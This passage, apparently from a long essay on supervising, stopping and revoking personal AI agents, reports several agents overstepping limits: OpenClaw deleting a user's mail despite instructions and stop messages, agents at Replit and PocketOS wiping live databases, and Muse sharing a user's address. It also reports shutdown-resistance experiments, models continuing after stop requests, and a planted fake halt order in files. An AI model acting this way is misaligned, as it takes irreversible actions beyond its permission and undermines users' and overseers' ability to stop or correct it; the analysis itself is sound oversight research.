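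Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now by watching it and stepping in when necessary. The survey of programmers partly supports this. Salerno and colleagues found that 69% interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, but 40% also let agents run with little active monitoring.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of supervision than it looks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Only some interruptions concern what the agent is allowed to do. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive.

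Watching also suits programming better than it suits most errands, because programmers can test code before they release it and often restore an earlier version. The traveller can't stop an email that her agent has already sent to the conference organizers.

Claude also stops on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Of all its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval. Offering a choice gives the user more say than a yes-or-no prompt because she can see the alternatives, although Claude still picks the options.

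### Fewer prompts in better places

Defenders of approval can reply that this evidence counts only against asking too often, and that a few well-placed questions would restore the user's judgement. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend limiting in advance what an agent may do alone, grouping related actions for review, and requiring explicit confirmation before a consequential step.

People seem to pay more attention when they have a reason to. In the survey of programmers, 77% of respondents checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. That suggests they think about plans, though it doesn't show that they catch dangerous ones more often. A plan contains more to disagree with, and users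 may reject one just to ask for a small change.

One group in Yan's study tested this remedy almost exactly. A language model let 8 harmless actions through and asked participants about the other 10, including every overstep. These participants blocked 54% of the oversteps, no better than the 60% in the group that answered all 18 prompts. The session took about 11 minutes, so there was probably little fatigue to relieve, and a fairer test would last for days. Still, the result shows that asking at the right moment isn't enough if the user doesn't see why that moment matters.

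The earlier illustration also shows that filtering prompts helps only if the user reads the remaining ones better than she read the old ones. Suppose a filter cuts her prompts from 50 a day to 5. Over 100 days, it shows her 90 of the 100 harmful requests and lets the other 10 through unseen. If she still catches only 17% of those she sees, she stops about 15 instead of 17, so the filter leaves her slightly worse off. It starts to help once she catches more than 19%, and if she catches half, she stops 45.

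Changing the content of the prompts could help with that. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language but didn't state that it went beyond the task. The traveller's prompt could read, "You asked for a flight. This also buys insurance." Salerno and colleagues suggest adding whether she can undo the action and how. Mitchell and colleagues suggest showing alternatives, or having her record her own choice before she sees the agent's. They concede that people may dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance. Choosing a hotel before seeing the agent's suggestion would also remove much of the point of delegating.

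Anthropic responded by handing most of the checking to software. In August 2026, it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Automated review can be better than a person at catching dangerous commands, because a command that wipes a database is dangerous whoever the user is. It is much less suited to choosing between a cheap flight at dawn and a more expensive one at noon, because the right choice depends on what the user wants. Software that screens out dangerous actions could leave the user with a few questions about their preferences. Under Horvitz's rule, the agent should also ask these questions if a wrong guess would bother the user more than being asked.

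Someone would still have to find out whether the traveller reads the approval requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among an agent's outputs to see whether the person in charge catches them. For example, a personal agent could occasionally propose a hotel in Porto for a trip to Lisbon. If the traveller approved it, the company would learn that her approval was no longer a reliable check, but it would also have to explain to her why the agent had proposed the wrong city.

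## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

If the traveller approves the hotel in Porto by mistake, she can still try to stop the agent, revoke its authority or undo the booking. Any one of these may be possible when the other two aren't.

Suppose a user's employer set up her agent and controls its connections, so she can't revoke its access herself. She presses stop after the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket but before it pays for a hotel. The agent halts, but she still has the ticket, and the agent can resume tomorrow with the same authority.

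In a different case, she can disconnect the agent from her accounts, but its app has frozen, so she can't halt it. She opens her email provider's settings and disconnects the mailbox. The agent can no longer email the conference organizers, but it keeps comparing hotels, and disconnecting the mailbox doesn't recall the emails it has already sent.

An agent might have finished its task an hour ago, after moving a meeting in a calendar that the user's employer controls. The user can no longer stop the task and can't revoke the agent's access, but she can move the meeting back. Because the agent still has access, it could move the meeting again next week.

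### The inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. The same approach had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to fit within the amount of text the model can handle. Her instruction to wait was lost during compaction.

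OpenClaw started deleting mail, and at 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

She later told the agent that it had stopped only once she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The agent apologized and promised it wouldn't happen again. The promise was unreliable because a later compaction could remove it as easily as the original instruction.

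Accounts differ on the damage. Wang and colleagues report that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. The posts on Willison's blog give no number.

### Asking it to stop and making it stop

An ordinary message doesn't interrupt an agent in the middle of an action. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, when a message arrives during a run, OpenClaw by default finishes the batch of tool calls it has already begun, then adds the message to the conversation for the model to read before choosing the next step. If a single command deletes 500 emails, a message sent after the first deletion won't prevent the other 499. Once the model reads the message, it still has to interpret it and comply.

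OpenClaw also recognizes certain phrases as commands. When a user sends one by itself, the software aborts the run, regardless of how the model would interpret it. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). Yue had used both, though the notes don't mention her. Her third message is on the current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. "Leave my inbox alone" isn't, so it would go to the model as an ordinary message. The documentation covers later versions of OpenClaw, so it doesn't show exactly what happened to each of Yue's messages in February.

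Replit's programming agent separates the two routes more visibly. In Replit's *Message Queue*, a queued message waits until the agent finishes its current turn, unless the user moves it forward, and a separate Stop control interrupts the turn. If a user types "stop" into the queue, the agent may not receive the request until it has finished the turn.

| How the user stops the agent | What has to work | What may continue anyway |
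|---|---|---|
| An ordinary message | The model has to receive it, understand it and comply | The action in progress, and everything after it if the model doesn't comply |
| A stop command or button | The software has to recognize it | Programs the agent started in the background |
| Ending the process | The user has to reach the machine or its controls | Requests already sent to a bank, an airline or another service |

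Yue could end the process because the agent ran on her own Mac mini. Grok Bot, Muse and dots run on their makers' machines, so their users can't do the same. They depend on the company's stop control, and on whether it halts the agent directly or relies on the model to follow a stop instruction.

### When stopping comes too late

Yue had minutes to act, but some failures leave no time. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. Four concern a user's ability to restrain, stop or repair what an agent does. They also separated incidents in which a person took part in each of the agent's contributions from those in which the agent worked more independently.

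| Kind of failure | Incidents | Person involved throughout | Agent more independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control: the user can't easily pause, redirect or restrict the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention: the problem becomes visible too late to prevent it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention: the user tries to stop the agent or hand over to a person, but doesn't regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
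| No effective repair: nobody can reverse or properly correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

These numbers don't show how often agents fail. The databases collect cases that caused harm or drew controversy, and nobody counts the times an agent stopped when told to. One incident can also appear in several rows. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences in size. It is still plausible that late intervention is mainly a problem with independent agents, because a person involved in every step has more chances to object before anything happens.

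In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a company's live database, even though the company's founder had imposed an explicit freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The founder had set the right limit, but only through instructions. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent treats a prohibition in a prompt as a request to weigh against others. If the founder had given the agent read-only access to the database, the deletion would have failed regardless of how the model interpreted the freeze.

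At PocketOS, a programming agent in Cursor was doing a routine job in a test environment. It used an access token that was issued for managing internet domains but also allowed destructive changes to the live system. In about nine seconds it deleted the company's live database and all the backups stored with it. Even a perfect stop button would hardly have helped, because someone would have had to notice the command, understand it and react within those nine seconds. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and a mandatory delay before deletions take effect would have given someone time to cancel it.

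Google's Antigravity agent was clearing the cache (temporary files) of a single project when it deleted everything on a section of the user's drive. The user lost the ability to undo the deletion when the agent chose a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Moving the files to the recycle bin would still have been a mistake, but the user would have lost much less.

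### Changing course halfway

Often a user wants the agent to keep working but with changed instructions. The traveller may remember during the search that she needs to be home by Thursday evening. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of such interruptions, built from 165 web tasks, including shopping, maps and forums. The user adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a condition. By default, the interruption comes 60% of the way through the run the agent would have made without it.

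The best of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 91 of the 165 tasks (55%) when the user added a requirement, and Mistral Large 3 completed 36 (22%). When the agents were not told about the new requirement but were still judged by what the user finally wanted, Opus completed 22 tasks and Mistral 14. So the agents did use the interruption, though they still often failed. When they adapted successfully, they mostly did so within about ten actions of the message.

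The comparison agents never learned of the change, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the trouble came from the interruptions and how much from the tasks themselves. All six models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better. The test was also easy in one respect, because no interruption invalidated work the agent had already done. If a traveller says "Porto, not Lisbon" after the agent has bought a ticket to Lisbon, the agent has to reverse the purchase as well as change its plan.

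Even when a change is well understood, the old plan may still be having effects when the change arrives. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in the software that runs language models. Across 18 trials in which they aborted a request, the receiving program got a total of 170 tokens (fragments of text) from the old plan after a new one had replaced it. Some of the output was already in a queue, and cancelling the request didn't remove it.

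Their solution gives each plan a version number and checks it before delivering any output. It blocks anything from an old version, even if the computer is still finishing that version's work. They summarize the rule as "revoke first, preserve second", meaning that the system cuts off the old plan's effects, then keeps whatever the new plan can reuse. This works inside the server, but it can't recall an order that has already reached an airline. If the agent submits a booking for the 5 p.m. flight just before the traveller asks for noon, it has to check whether the first booking went through, or she may end up with both.

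Stale information causes a similar problem after a pause. An agent that resumes with yesterday's search results may try to buy a seat that is no longer available or move a meeting that somebody else has already moved. It should check again before it acts, even if the user's instructions haven't changed.

### Going back

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six ways for a company's software to intervene in an agent's work. The software can pause the agent, refer a decision to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify an action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back an effect. The first five can stop an agent from buying a $900 fare, but only rollback deals with a fare it has already paid for.

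The simplest form of rollback uses a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state. If an agent ruins a document, the user can restore the version from before the run, but she loses any good changes made since then, including her own. Frequent checkpoints are therefore more useful than a single one at the start. The agent must also be unable to delete the checkpoints. At PocketOS, the same token could delete both the database and its backups.

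A checkpoint can't restore an airline's records or a colleague's memory, so the user has to offset effects on the outside world with a new action, called a compensating action. She can cancel the hotel booking, ask for a refund or send the organizers a correction. Compensation is rarely complete, since the hotel may charge a fee and the organizers have still read the first email.

Sometimes no compensating action exists. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while exploring a booking system, to test what it could do. When the user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. That member had never dealt with the agent and had no way to stop it.

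Compensation also complicates the order in which a user should act. If the traveller disconnects the agent's card and mailbox at once, the agent can do no more harm through them, but it also can't cancel the hotel or write to the airline. If the mistake was innocent, she may do better to stop the agent, have it reverse the bookings, and then revoke its authority. If she no longer trusts it, she should revoke its authority first and make the cancellations herself. Stopping the agent isn't enough in that case, because its logins may still work.

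Wang and colleagues conclude that designers can't add reversibility afterwards, because whether an action can be reversed depends on what it leaves intact. An agent that can only buy refundable fares, save drafts and move files to the recycle bin will sometimes pay more or work more slowly, but its user can reverse far more of what it does.

### Why an agent would accept being stopped

All of this assumes that the agent doesn't resist being stopped. An agent designed only to complete its task has some reason to resist, because it can't complete the task once halted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", though the reasoning applies even if the agent has no fear of death.

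*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when an agent would do better to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot is trying to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. An agent can bypass her by disabling the switch, or by doing something like buying a ticket before she has time to object.

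Suppose a proposed booking has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the traveller and a 30% chance of being worth −10. She knows which it is, but the agent doesn't. If the agent acts at once, the booking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and she judges perfectly, she allows only the good bookings, so leaving the decision to her is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, 3 more than acting at once.

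Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options if the person always chooses what is best for her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be good or bad for her. If the agent is certain which it is, waiting has no advantage.

But the traveller may give the wrong answer. Let *e* be the chance that she does, whether the booking is good or bad. The value of waiting is then 0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 10, or 7 − 10*e*. At an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 6. At 30% it is worth 4, the same as acting at once, and above 30% the agent does better to act without asking her. When gains and losses are equal, as they are here, the agent should defer to her only if her chance of error is lower than the chance that the booking is bad.

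Unlike Horvitz's rule for when an agent should ask, which includes a penalty for asking and assumes the answer is always right, this allows for wrong answers but includes no penalty. A real agent has to deal with both wrong answers and the drawbacks of asking.

The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it has a clear task and the toddler can't judge its driving. For adults, they replace the constant *e* with a more forgiving kind of error, in which mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. A traveller who often confuses two similar hotels but always notices a flight to the wrong country would still be worth deferring to. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other beliefs and kinds of human error.

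### Where the argument breaks down

Overconfidence is as harmful here as it is under Horvitz's rule. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a good booking at 95% when it is really 70%, and the traveller misjudges bookings 10% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5, so it books without waiting for her. At the true 70%, acting is worth 4 and waiting 6. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a mistake in the agent's model of what people value can lead it to ignore an instruction to shut down, and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a wrong model of human preferences can make a robot less obedient than it should be. An error in the agent's model can therefore make it ignore the switch when the user needs it most.

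Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful. The loss grows with the number of options the agent has to choose from, which is large for a personal agent arranging a trip.

The agent may also know things the user doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

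| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the agent runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even an agent that shares her aims and knows that she reasons perfectly does best by sometimes bypassing her.

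The agent could tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues confirm that if it can pass on everything it has observed, it can safely leave the decision to her. But if it can pass on only some of what it has observed, the best policy can sometimes be less deferential than if it couldn't communicate at all. A personal agent that has read 3,000 emails and 40 hotel pages can't put all of that into an approval request, so its user will usually decide with less information than it has.

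Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap in their game, which lets the agent learn what the person wants only from her decision about the off switch. If the agent has other sources of information, such as a mailbox full of private letters, it may do better to disable the switch, learn what she wants from them, and then decide for itself.

The game also leaves out the user's right to decide. It treats her decision only as evidence of what is good for her, but the traveller is entitled to halt a booking even if doing so is a mistake.

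Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) comes closer to respecting that claim. Corrigible agents let people correct them or shut them down, and Nayebi proves that a small set of values is enough to guarantee corrigibility in a version of Garber's game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the approach as lexicographic, meaning that no amount of a lower-ranked value can outweigh a higher-ranked one. It also notes that the approach doesn't require the agent to be unsure of what people want. If accepting a stop ranks above finishing the task, the agent should stop however confident it is in the booking. The proof applies to agents that have these values, and developers would still have to build such an agent.

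### What agents do when told to stop

Language models don't work through the off-switch game before each action, and training may matter more than such calculations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalizing shutdown avoidance during training could make deference a stable habit. Experiments are needed to test whether it has.

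In one experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that such results support fears of catastrophe. The models had a task and no reason to think the shutdown mattered more. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared when they told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen. This is a fair reply to the claim that models try to preserve themselves, but it is less reassuring for someone in Yue's position, who had no time to explain the procedure.

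*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded programming sessions and tested how seven newer models responded. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request came from the operator. They failed to comply in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of cases across three sets of sessions. Sometimes a model confirmed the signature and still didn't stop, because it put the unfinished work first. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was nearly used up, it responded that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

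Without the signature check, agents generally complied less often. On one set of tasks, the share of requests that Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to follow rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen 3.8 27B's share rose from 11.7% to 47.5%. Some of this caution is reasonable, because an agent reads many texts that its user didn't write. When Biyani and colleagues hid a fake order to halt in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it in 26 of 32 runs, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none.

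The words "Stop now" could appear on a hotel's web page as well as in a message from the traveller using the agent. A model that has only the text to go on therefore risks either ignoring its user or obeying a stranger. A stop button outside the conversation avoids this problem, because the software can check who is signed in when somebody presses it and can stop the agent without relying on the model to comply.

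## Withdrawing an agent's authority

A stopped agent keeps its authority, even if the stop button works every time. To end the delegation after her trip to Lisbon, the traveller has to revoke the agent's authority over her mailbox, calendar and card.

### What complete revocation involves

Withdrawing an agent's authority takes more than disconnecting an account. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys ways to keep agents within their authority and describes several things that can outlast a permission. A sub-agent, which does part of a task for another agent, can keep working after the main agent changes its plan. A stored result can remain after the agent loses access to its source, and a queued action can remain pending after its approval ends.

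Suppose the traveller's agent is still watching her mail for schedule changes when she gets home. It has queued a message to the conference organizers for Monday and given a sub-agent access to her calendar. It has also been emailing the hotel, which has offered her a room for next year's conference. Fully revoking the agent's authority then involves six tasks, some for her and some for the companies that run the software.

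| Job | On the Lisbon trip | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent | Delete the instruction to watch for schedule changes | It keeps trying to do the task |
| Disable its credentials | Make the mailbox, calendar and card refuse it | It can still act, whatever she told it |
| Cancel pending actions | Withdraw Monday's message | The organizers receive it anyway |
| Cut off sub-agents | End the sub-agent's access to her calendar | It keeps reading or moving her meetings |
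| Tell third parties | Write to the hotel | The hotel accepts a booking from the agent |
| Deal with retained data | Delete copies of her mail and passport number | The agent can still use or reveal them |

Telling an agent that its authority has been withdrawn is useful even after its credentials stop working, because an agent that sees only a failed login may look for another way to finish the task, much as Codex did after a programmer refused its requests. But telling it isn't enough on its own. The AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a guide for users from Spain's data protection authority, warns that limits written into an instruction steer the agent but don't replace permissions.

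Withdrawing an agent's authority may not stop its pending actions. If the agent scheduled the traveller's Monday message with her email provider, the provider can send it without further instructions from the agent. Zhou and Zhang add that a missing confirmation can leave it unclear whether a message went out, and a retry may then send it twice. The traveller therefore has to check her outbox and sent mail as well as the agent's list of tasks.

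### Tokens, expiry and delay

The traveller usually connects her mailbox through OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one application access to an account held with another. The agent receives a token instead of her password. The token is a string of characters that represents the permission she granted. An access token opens the mailbox, and a refresh token lets the agent get a new access token when the old one expires.

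*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how an application can cancel its tokens. The application sends a token to the server that manages the permission, which checks that the token belongs to that application and then invalidates it. The standard requires servers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends that they support cancelling access tokens.

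How quickly a cancellation takes effect depends on the design of the access token. Some tokens are only references, so the mail service has to look up the permission each time the agent presents one. Cancellation then takes effect quickly, apart from any delay while the servers update. Other tokens contain all the information the mail service needs to decide, so it can accept them without a lookup. Unless the provider has built an extra channel for cancellations, such a token works until it expires.

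Suppose the agent gets a one-hour access token at 2:00 and the traveller disconnects her mailbox at 2:10. The server cancels the refresh token, so the agent can't get another access token, but the one it has may work until 3:00. The agent at PocketOS deleted a live database in far less than fifty minutes. If access tokens lasted five minutes, the agent would lose access within five minutes of the disconnection, but an agent working around the clock would need 288 tokens a day instead of 24.

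Under this standard, the application sends the request to cancel its tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues had in mind a user who logs out of an application or uninstalls it. The application then has its tokens cancelled, so that no permission remains without her knowledge. This depends on the application's maker sending the request. If the traveller deletes the agent's app from her phone and the maker sends no request, the agent, which runs in the cloud, may still be able to read her mail.

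She can also withdraw the permission through her email provider, which the standard allows for separately. This is safer if she has stopped trusting the agent, because it doesn't depend on the agent's maker. An app that shows "Disconnected" as soon as the user taps the button may be wrong, because the server may reply that it is temporarily unavailable. The app then has to assume that the token still exists and try again later.

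In an emergency, a user may not know which tokens an agent holds. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, would let a sign-in provider or a security tool ask a server to revoke all of a user's tokens and make her sign in again. This would revoke even a token she had forgotten, but it would also disconnect every other application that relies on that server for access to her account.

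### Acting as the user or under its own name

A token issued to the agent's maker lets the server tell the agent from its user. But personal agents also work through websites, where they may be signed in as the user. Security specialists call this impersonation, even when no one intends to deceive. The website then attributes the agent's actions to the user. Alternatively, the agent can have its own identity and a credential that names the person it acts for.

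Impersonation makes it hard to cut off an agent without also cutting off its user. Suppose the traveller is signed in to her airline account on her phone and laptop, and her agent is signed in on its cloud machine. If the airline lists the three sessions, she can end the agent's, provided she can recognize it. If it doesn't, she has to sign out on all three machines and perhaps change her password. She may not be able to tell from the airline's records what the agent did, because they list its actions as hers. If the agent had its own credential, the airline could reject that credential without ending her sessions.

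*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials of this kind, built on OAuth and related standards. A service that receives one could verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person permitted what it is trying to do. For a holiday booking, the paper recommends that the booking service store the traveller's card and enforce a spending limit on the agent, rather than that she type her card details into the agent's instructions. She could withdraw the agent's permission to spend without cancelling her card.

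In another example from South and colleagues, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and opens all the patient records, including a video that the agent can't process. South and colleagues use the example to show why a service needs to know an agent's limitations. The login also creates a problem for revocation, because the portal has only the doctor's permission on file and can't withdraw the agent's access without withdrawing the doctor's too.

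They also suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for work and private life. The traveller's employer could then end her agent's access to the company calendar when she changes jobs, and she could keep using the agent for her own errands.

Websites partly determine whether agents get their own credentials. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a user may operate her account through an automated proxy. They define a delegation right as her authority to let such a proxy use privileges she already has. This authority must be revocable, limited in scope and "identity-preserving", meaning that the agent represents the user and doesn't become a new owner of the account. An agent with its own credential could meet the identity condition.

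Zhang and Xu acknowledge that a website has good reasons to restrict automated use, such as preventing fraud, but may also use restrictions to protect its business. If an airline refuses to admit agents at all, a traveller may still use one by letting it sign in as her, which makes the agent harder to control. Zhang and Xu propose that certified agents receive protected access, on conditions that include revocability. A website would then have a reason to recognize agents openly. They support the proposal with an economic model and illustrative simulations, so how real websites would respond remains uncertain.

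Some systems never give the agent credentials. Zhou and Zhang describe designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials and carries out the requests it accepts from the agent. If the traveller's agent used 20 services this way, she could cut it off from all of them by closing its connection to the intermediary. However, she would have to trust the intermediary, and closing the connection would not end the agent's access to a website where it had signed in directly.

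### When an agent has passed authority on

Cutting off the main agent may also affect the agents it works with. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) studies what should happen when one agent has received the same authority from several others. It represents the agents as points in a graph, with an arrow wherever one has passed authority to another. An agent is authorized as long as at least one unbroken route leads to it from the source, here the user.

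Suppose the traveller gives her personal agent access to her calendar. The personal agent passes this access to a flight agent and a hotel agent, and both pass it to the same scheduling agent, which finds times for meetings. The scheduling agent therefore holds its authority by two routes. It then passes the access to a reminder service.

Now the traveller's plans change, and the flight agent withdraws what it gave the scheduling agent. A simple system would cut off the scheduling agent and everything downstream of it. Under the rule in *VERA*, nobody loses access, because the route through the hotel agent remains. If G is the graph and *e* the arrow removed, the agents that should lose authority are

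reach(G) − reach(G without *e*),

where reach(G) is the set of agents that a route from the user leads to. In other words, an agent loses its authority only if every route to it used the arrow that has gone. A computer can find these agents by tracing the routes twice, once with the arrow and once without it.

| Authority withdrawn | Who loses it under the rule in *VERA* | Who loses it if everything downstream is cut |
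|---|---|---|
| From flight agent to scheduling agent | Nobody | Scheduling agent and reminder service |
| From hotel agent to scheduling agent | Nobody | Scheduling agent and reminder service |
| Both of these at once | Scheduling agent and reminder service | Scheduling agent and reminder service |
| From personal agent to flight agent | Flight agent | Flight agent, scheduling agent and reminder service |
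| From traveller to personal agent | All five | All five |

In the third row, neither withdrawal alone cuts off any agent, but together they leave no route to the scheduling agent. The system therefore has to remove both arrows before it looks for the remaining routes. If it checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph and combines the results, it will fail to cut off the scheduling agent.

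The reverse error can occur when more than one company is involved. If another company runs the reminder service, the first company may cut off the scheduling agent but not the reminder service beyond it. Liu and colleagues call this under-revocation and treat it as a security failure. Cutting off an agent that still has a valid route is over-revocation, which interrupts legitimate work.

The researchers tested the rule on 500 recorded runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. The runs covered 25 combinations of workflow and input, each repeated 20 times. In 13 of the combinations, an agent received authority from more than one other agent, and in 8 the sharing was between organizations. The rule preserved authority in 320 cases where cutting everything downstream would have removed it. In 200 randomly generated graphs, cutting everything downstream removed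 too much authority in 63.5% to 100% of withdrawals, depending on how the researchers chose the withdrawals. The random graphs were stress tests, and neither set of results shows how often personal agents share authority in ordinary use.

The rule also doesn't suit every reason a user might have for withdrawing authority. If the traveller withdraws it because the scheduling agent keeps moving her meetings, she won't want that agent to keep its authority through the hotel agent. She needs to revoke all of the scheduling agent's authority, whoever granted it. Liu and colleagues accept that this broader kind of revocation suits other purposes, such as dealing with a stolen key. Their rule also doesn't cover an agent that needs permission from two others at once, which should lose its authority if either permission is withdrawn.

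A forgotten permission could surprise her more. Suppose she connected the scheduling agent to her calendar herself last year. When she withdraws her personal agent's authority, the flight and hotel agents lose theirs too, but the scheduling agent and the reminder service keep working. This is correct, because she authorized the scheduling agent separately, but she may still believe she has cut off everything. A good revocation screen would list the agents that still have access and the permission each one relies on.

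With personal agents, cutting off too many is often a milder mistake than cutting off too few. The user can reconnect an agent she still needs, but one that keeps its access may do harm before she finds out. Liu and colleagues don't address how quickly notice of a withdrawal spreads, so even if the list of agents to cut off is right, each may keep working until its own token expires.

### Actual and apparent authority

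The hotel in Lisbon may not learn of the withdrawal. The law of agency, which has long dealt with this problem among people, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority if the principal, the person it acts for, has given it permission. It has apparent authority if the principal's words or conduct lead someone else to reasonably believe that it has permission.

An agent's actual and apparent authority can end at different times. A principal can normally end actual authority at any time, even if she promised to keep the agent on for longer, though breaking the promise may make her liable for damages. Apparent authority can continue until the person dealing with the agent has notice that the actual authority has ended.

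Suppose the traveller had used a human assistant and told the hotel that he handles her bookings. She dismisses him on Monday, and on Tuesday he accepts the room for next year's conference. He no longer has permission, but the hotel has no way of knowing that, so she may be bound by the booking. She could try to recover the money from him.

These rules don't transfer directly to software, which isn't a legal person and has no money to repay the user. A court might hold her to the booking for other reasons, for example by treating the agent as her tool. But as with a human agent, withdrawing permission doesn't by itself correct what other people believe about the agent, especially if the user gave them that belief.

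Software has one advantage over the dismissed assistant. If the hotel's booking system checks the agent's credential before each transaction, the hotel will find out that the credential has been cancelled when the agent next tries to book. A clerk reading email gets no such notice. Grok Bot, for instance, can write from its own address, which disconnecting the user's mailbox wouldn't necessarily close. If it wrote again, the clerk would see another message in a friendly exchange that began a week ago. The traveller should write to the hotel herself. She should also save the agent's log before disconnecting the agent, since the log may be her only list of the people it contacted.

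Other people can't withdraw their trust in an agent they don't know exists. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, Muse agreed to a sale, gave the buyer Robb's home address, and wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account when the buyer arrived late at night.

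If Robb had disconnected Muse an hour earlier, he would have prevented that last message, but the buyer would still have had his address and a reason to come. Apparent authority does not fit the case well, because it concerns people who believe they are dealing with a representative, and the buyer thought he was dealing with Robb. A court might treat the messages as Robb's own. The AEPD advises users to make sure others can tell whether they are hearing from the person or the assistant, and warns that users may be responsible for actions they have allowed an agent to take. An agent that identifies itself also makes revocation easier, because the user can later tell the same people that it no longer acts for her.

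### Data that stays behind

Claire Vo, an Instinct user, received an inbox summary hours after disconnecting. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) reports that when she asked for an explanation, the bot replied that it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches. If so, the disconnection may have worked as designed, with the summary drawn from the stored copies. However, a bot's description of its own workings is weak evidence. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* also reports that Instinct kept and summarized email after users revoked access, but it adds little independent support because it draws on a TechCrunch report that The AI Downside also cites.

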